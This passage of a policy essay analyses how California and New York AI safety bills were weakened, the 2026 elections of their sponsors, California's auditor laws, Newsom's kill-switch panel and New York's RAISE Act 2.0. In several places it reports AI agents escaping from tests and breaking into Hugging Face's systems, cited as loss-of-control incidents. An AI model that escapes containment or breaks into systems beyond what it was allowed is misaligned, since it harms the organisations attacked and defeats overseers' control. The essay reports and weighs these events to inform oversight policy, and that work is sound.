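None of this explains much of Newsom's veto in 2024, when no other state had a law for California to match and Trump was not yet back in office. The tech industry's importance to the state explains more of it. But the industry was just as important a year later, when he signed SB 53 over the objections of the main trade groups. His economic interests probably limited how strict a law he would accept, without making him refuse every law.

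Both governors had done much the same before. Newsom had rejected limits on self-driving trucks with a similar argument about competitiveness, while signing narrower AI bills. Hochul signed several bills on AI and social media in December 2025, including one that makes government agencies disclose how they use AI, but rejected a health-data privacy bill. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes this as her usual attempt to balance progressive groups and business. She had also blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI, well before Conway's fundraiser or the attack on Bores. Someone could have predicted a weaker RAISE Act from that record without knowing who her donors were.

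Donations therefore look like the weakest part of the case against either governor. The industry's economic importance and its ability to punish politicians are more convincing, because its opponents could not match either. The people who paid for the October dinner may have helped Bores get a hearing or helped prevent a veto, but they could not promise New York jobs or credibly threaten to spend $50 million against Hochul.

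Hochul's calendars might show whether she met the companies or their investors while her staff wrote the redline. New York Focus expected that, at the current pace of disclosure, voters would not see the entries for that period until after the November election.

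## What followed in 2026 for the sponsors and the dropped provisions

Bores lost his race for Congress in June 2026, and Wiener won his in November. In the months between, AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Newsom then began promoting safeguards he had rejected in 2024, and Hochul said New York might look into one of them. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September, but most of the provisions the sponsors had dropped exist only as proposals.

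### Bores's defeat

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in Manhattan, where Democrats outnumber Republicans seven to one. On 23 June he lost to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, who won about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Hochul endorsed Lasher, who had been her director of policy and had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act.

Super PACs with ties to AI spent more than $27 million on the race, about 70% of it to support Bores, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. The total excludes spending by former mayor Michael Bloomberg's own super PAC, which backed Lasher.

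| Super PAC | Main backers | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Perplexity | More than $8 million | Defeat Bores |
| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | At least $10 million | Elect Lasher |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Anthropic, indirectly | More than $13 million | Elect Bores |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive | $3.3 million | Elect Bores |
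| DREAM NYC | AI workers and people linked to AI safety | $2.5 million | Elect Bores |

Including Bloomberg's money, the two sides spent nearly the same amount, roughly $18 million and $19 million, so Leading the Future's $8 million may not have decided the result of Bores's race.

Lasher was the favourite from the start. He was a protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, who had represented the area for more than 30 years. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave Bores a 10% chance in November 2025, when Leading the Future announced its campaign against him, and 31% on the day before the vote. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him better known, as some people concluded, but Lasher's chances also rose over the same period, from 61% to 68%, so Bores gained mainly at the expense of the other candidates. In polls, Bores was nine points behind Lasher in April and within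 four points in May, when some polls showed him ahead.

Voters also had no clear choice between a supporter and an opponent of AI regulation, because both leading candidates had put their names to the same bill. Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which is weak evidence of whether voters wanted a release ban. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not be "taking my cues" from either of the two big AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat.

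Hochul had an obvious reason to endorse Bores's opponent, who was her former aide, so the endorsement doesn't look like revenge for the RAISE Act. Our Town Downtown reported that she attended the former aide's victory party and praised his ideas. But Bores had accepted her rewrite of the bill and co-hosted a fundraiser for her, and he got little visible return for his cooperation.

Before the vote, Bores wrote in *Alex Bores: Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that his defeat would have a chilling effect in every statehouse. That effect did not last in New York at least, where another Assembly member, Jordan Wright, joined Gounardes four months after Bores lost in introducing a stricter bill than the one that had made Bores a target. But the summer's incidents had changed the politics by then, so the new bill doesn't show that Leading the Future's threat would have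 failed without them.

### Wiener and Hochul win

In November, Wiener won the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi is giving up. His opponent, city supervisor and fellow Democrat Connie Chan, conceded the day after the election. Wiener led 55.5% to 44.5% with 57% of ballots counted, according to The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms*.

Pelosi had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in May 2026 she endorsed Chan. KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported that she praised Chan's work on health care, education and labour, so her support cannot be attributed to AI. The war in Gaza was a central issue in the campaign. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) reported that Wiener did mention AI in his victory statements, in one case promising that people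 and "not massive corporations" would decide what works for the country. His win shows that a sponsor could fight the AI industry for two years and still get elected in its home city, but it is not evidence that voters chose him for doing so.

Hochul won her own election easily, leading Bruce Blakeman by more than 20 points with 87.6% of the vote counted, according to Hudson Valley Post's *New York Election Results* (2026). WXXI News' *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (2026) described $30 million of advertisements about energy rebates, childcare and a pause on building data centres. She had signed an order in July that stopped construction of large data centres for a year, which suggests that she was willing to annoy the technology industry over electricity and land. Neither that order nor the rest of her campaign is much evidence of how voters judged the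 RAISE Act.

### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

Wiener agreed to compulsory audits in SB 53 in July 2025 but lost them in negotiations that September. Two other Democrats later took up part of the idea. State Senator Jerry McNerney sponsored SB 813, and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee that had added the audits to SB 53, sponsored AB 1405. Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted Bauer-Kahan as saying that industry could not "simply grade its own homework". Her committee's staff had made nearly the same comparison in 2025.

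Despite that headline, neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. They regulate the auditors instead, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains:

- **AB 1405** creates a compulsory register for anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could affect their judgement. They also may not assign someone who was responsible for the matter at the audited company in the past 12 months. They must keep their reports for ten years.
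- **SB 813** lets auditors apply for a higher, voluntary status as an "independent verification organization". They have to show the state that they know how to assess AI risks, and then report every year on their methods and funding.

SB 813 gives developers one incentive to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the fact that the company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Mondaq article describes this as a possible mitigating factor. But an audit can also leave a record of problems the company never fixed. Developers with good practices therefore have more reason to commission one than developers with bad practices, whose models most need checking.

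The two laws help to set up an auditing industry but do not restore the yearly audits that Wiener's deleted SB 53 clause would have required from 2030. AB 1405 originally required the register by January 2029, but Newsom has ordered his officials to complete the main work by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). If legislators then made audits compulsory, the first ones could take place before 2030.

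OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported both of these bills, though neither required it to buy an audit. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the association feared that California would set up its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits, which neither Wiener nor Bores got through negotiations. A developer covered by the Illinois law will need an auditor regardless of what California does, so Californians may benefit from a duty their own state dropped. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a fair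 objection to a law that fixes particular safety tests, but a weaker one to an audit that only checks whether a company did what its own framework promised.

### Newsom's second group of experts

On 18 September, nine days after signing the auditing laws, Newsom ordered state agencies and a new group of experts to recommend stronger ones. He wanted advice on placing auditors inside AI companies, having outsiders verify safety frameworks and widening the definition of a critical safety incident. He also asked about a "kill switch" to shut a model down in an emergency. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) noted that the version of SB 1047 he vetoed had required one.

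The group reported in two months, compared with almost nine for Newsom's first working group. Its four members were Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Gillian Hadfield and Jason Goldman, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of them had led the earlier group.

Their recommendations, which Newsom released on 18 November, go well beyond the 2025 report. They would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release. Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down. State officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The state could also limit the use of AI to design new AI.

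In ordinary audits, the company being checked usually chooses and pays the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. To address this weakness, the expert panel suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

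Several other proposals would reverse the September 2025 cuts to SB 53. They would extend whistleblower protection to contractors, whom Wiener had dropped, and to former employees. Developers would have to report more kinds of incidents, and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days. That deadline is shorter than the 72 hours Bores and Gounardes counted among their main gains from Hochul.

Newsom risks little by recommending all this. Legislators cannot introduce the necessary bills until 7 December, and Xavier Becerra replaces him as governor in January, so Becerra will probably have to decide how much of the plan to sign. Newsom had suggested a special legislative session in September, which might have sent a bill to him instead. During his campaign, Becerra supported funding for CalCompute, Wiener's public computing cluster, and the experts suggest paying for it with a surcharge on auditors'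 fees.

### New York's office and a second RAISE Act

The office that Bores and Gounardes won in the December deal is now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at an AI security company. As deputy director, he will oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that developers would have to start registering in November and that enforcement would begin in January.

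That left Gilman little more than three months to prepare. DIGIT will receive incident reports and quarterly risk assessments from some of the world's richest companies. It must also report every year on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. An office with one full-time employee would struggle to check what the companies submit.

Bores, Gounardes and Attorney General Letitia James joined Hochul at the announcement. Hochul called the law necessary "to ensure technological progress does not come at our own peril" and described Trump's approach as an "abdication of responsibility". She also said the state could investigate safeguards such as a kill switch, but did not promise to require one. Her redline had removed the release ban nine months earlier.

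James's office had issued an alert the previous week about a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development. The portal does not replace the protection against retaliation that the sponsors dropped from the RAISE Act before it passed.

At the end of October Gounardes and Wright introduced S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. Bores is not its lead Assembly sponsor, although Hochul signed another of his bills that month, on chatbots and children. The new bill brings back several parts of the original RAISE Act in a different form:

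- **Coverage.** It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, explains that this is meant to include well-funded companies with no public products, which escape the present revenue test.
- **Audits.** State-licensed examiners would evaluate companies' safety practices, with an outside audit every year.
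- **Dangerous models.** The attorney general could ask a court to halt dangerous activity or restrict a model's deployment in New York. The December agreement had removed both the release ban and her power under the Act to seek injunctions.
- **Fines.** A company could pay up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, three times the highest fine in the bill the Legislature passed in 2025.

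Other parts are new. DIGIT could limit the computing power that companies use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce a catastrophic risk. Companies would report every quarter on how much of their research was done by AI, and would have 72 hours to report a significant increase in risk.

Ben Snyder of Encode, which also supported the first RAISE Act, considers the provision for examiners one of the most important. He told Fox-Sowell that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only a few days and limited access to company information.

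The table compares the main provisions lost in 2024 and 2025 with the law in late 2026 and the two new proposals.

| Provision lost | Law in late 2026 | Newsom's experts | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Voluntary in California, yearly in Illinois | Compulsory, by licensed auditors | Yearly, by licensed examiners |
| Incident reports before anyone is hurt | Required only in a few cases in California and New York | More incidents covered, within 48 hours | Significant increases in risk, within 72 hours |
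| Ability to shut a model down | Not required in California or New York | Required, and the state could order a shutdown | The state could limit computing power |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | None in California or New York | Emergency shutdown instead | Court orders could restrict deployment |

In early November the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. Unfinished bills expire at the end of New York's two-year session, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again in January. It would then go through the same process as the first one, including the months when Hochul can ask for a rewrite.

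### Why the governors changed their position

The incidents explain the timing better than anything the sponsors did. Wiener had been arguing for a shutdown requirement since early 2024 without persuading Newsom. Newsom's March 2026 AI order only explored stronger standards for companies that sell to the state, according to the California Governor's Office's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026). Six months later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had also escaped from tests, Newsom asked for the kill switch. In his September order, he called for critical safety incidents to include loss-of-control events such as the Hugging Face attack.

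The auditing laws are a partial exception. Legislators set a 2029 deadline for the register, which does not look like a response to an emergency. Newsom moved the deadline up by about a year only after the summer's events.

The companies' change of position helped too. Less than a week before Newsom's order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. Newsom used this in his statement, saying that AI chief executives were "begging for regulation", according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. In the bargaining model, a governor who expects less anger from the industry will sign a stricter law. But the companies' change of position was hardly a separate cause, since they were responding to the same dangers, and in some cases to the behaviour of their own models. Their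 general support for a slowdown also does not mean they will accept a state official with the power to switch off their products.

Both governors also had political reasons to act. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes Newsom as a likely presidential candidate in 2028, and public alarm about AI was growing while Trump dismissed it. Hochul criticised Trump's AI policy six weeks before an election in which she constantly linked her opponent to him.

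The sponsors' earlier work influenced what the governors proposed more than when they proposed it. Newsom's officials could return to a shutdown clause that Wiener had drafted and to a wider definition of incidents that had been in SB 53 until September 2025. In New York, the sponsors had secured an office that a second bill could give more power. The compromises also left gaps. The Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so supporters of a stricter law could cite it as an example of what Wiener had lost.
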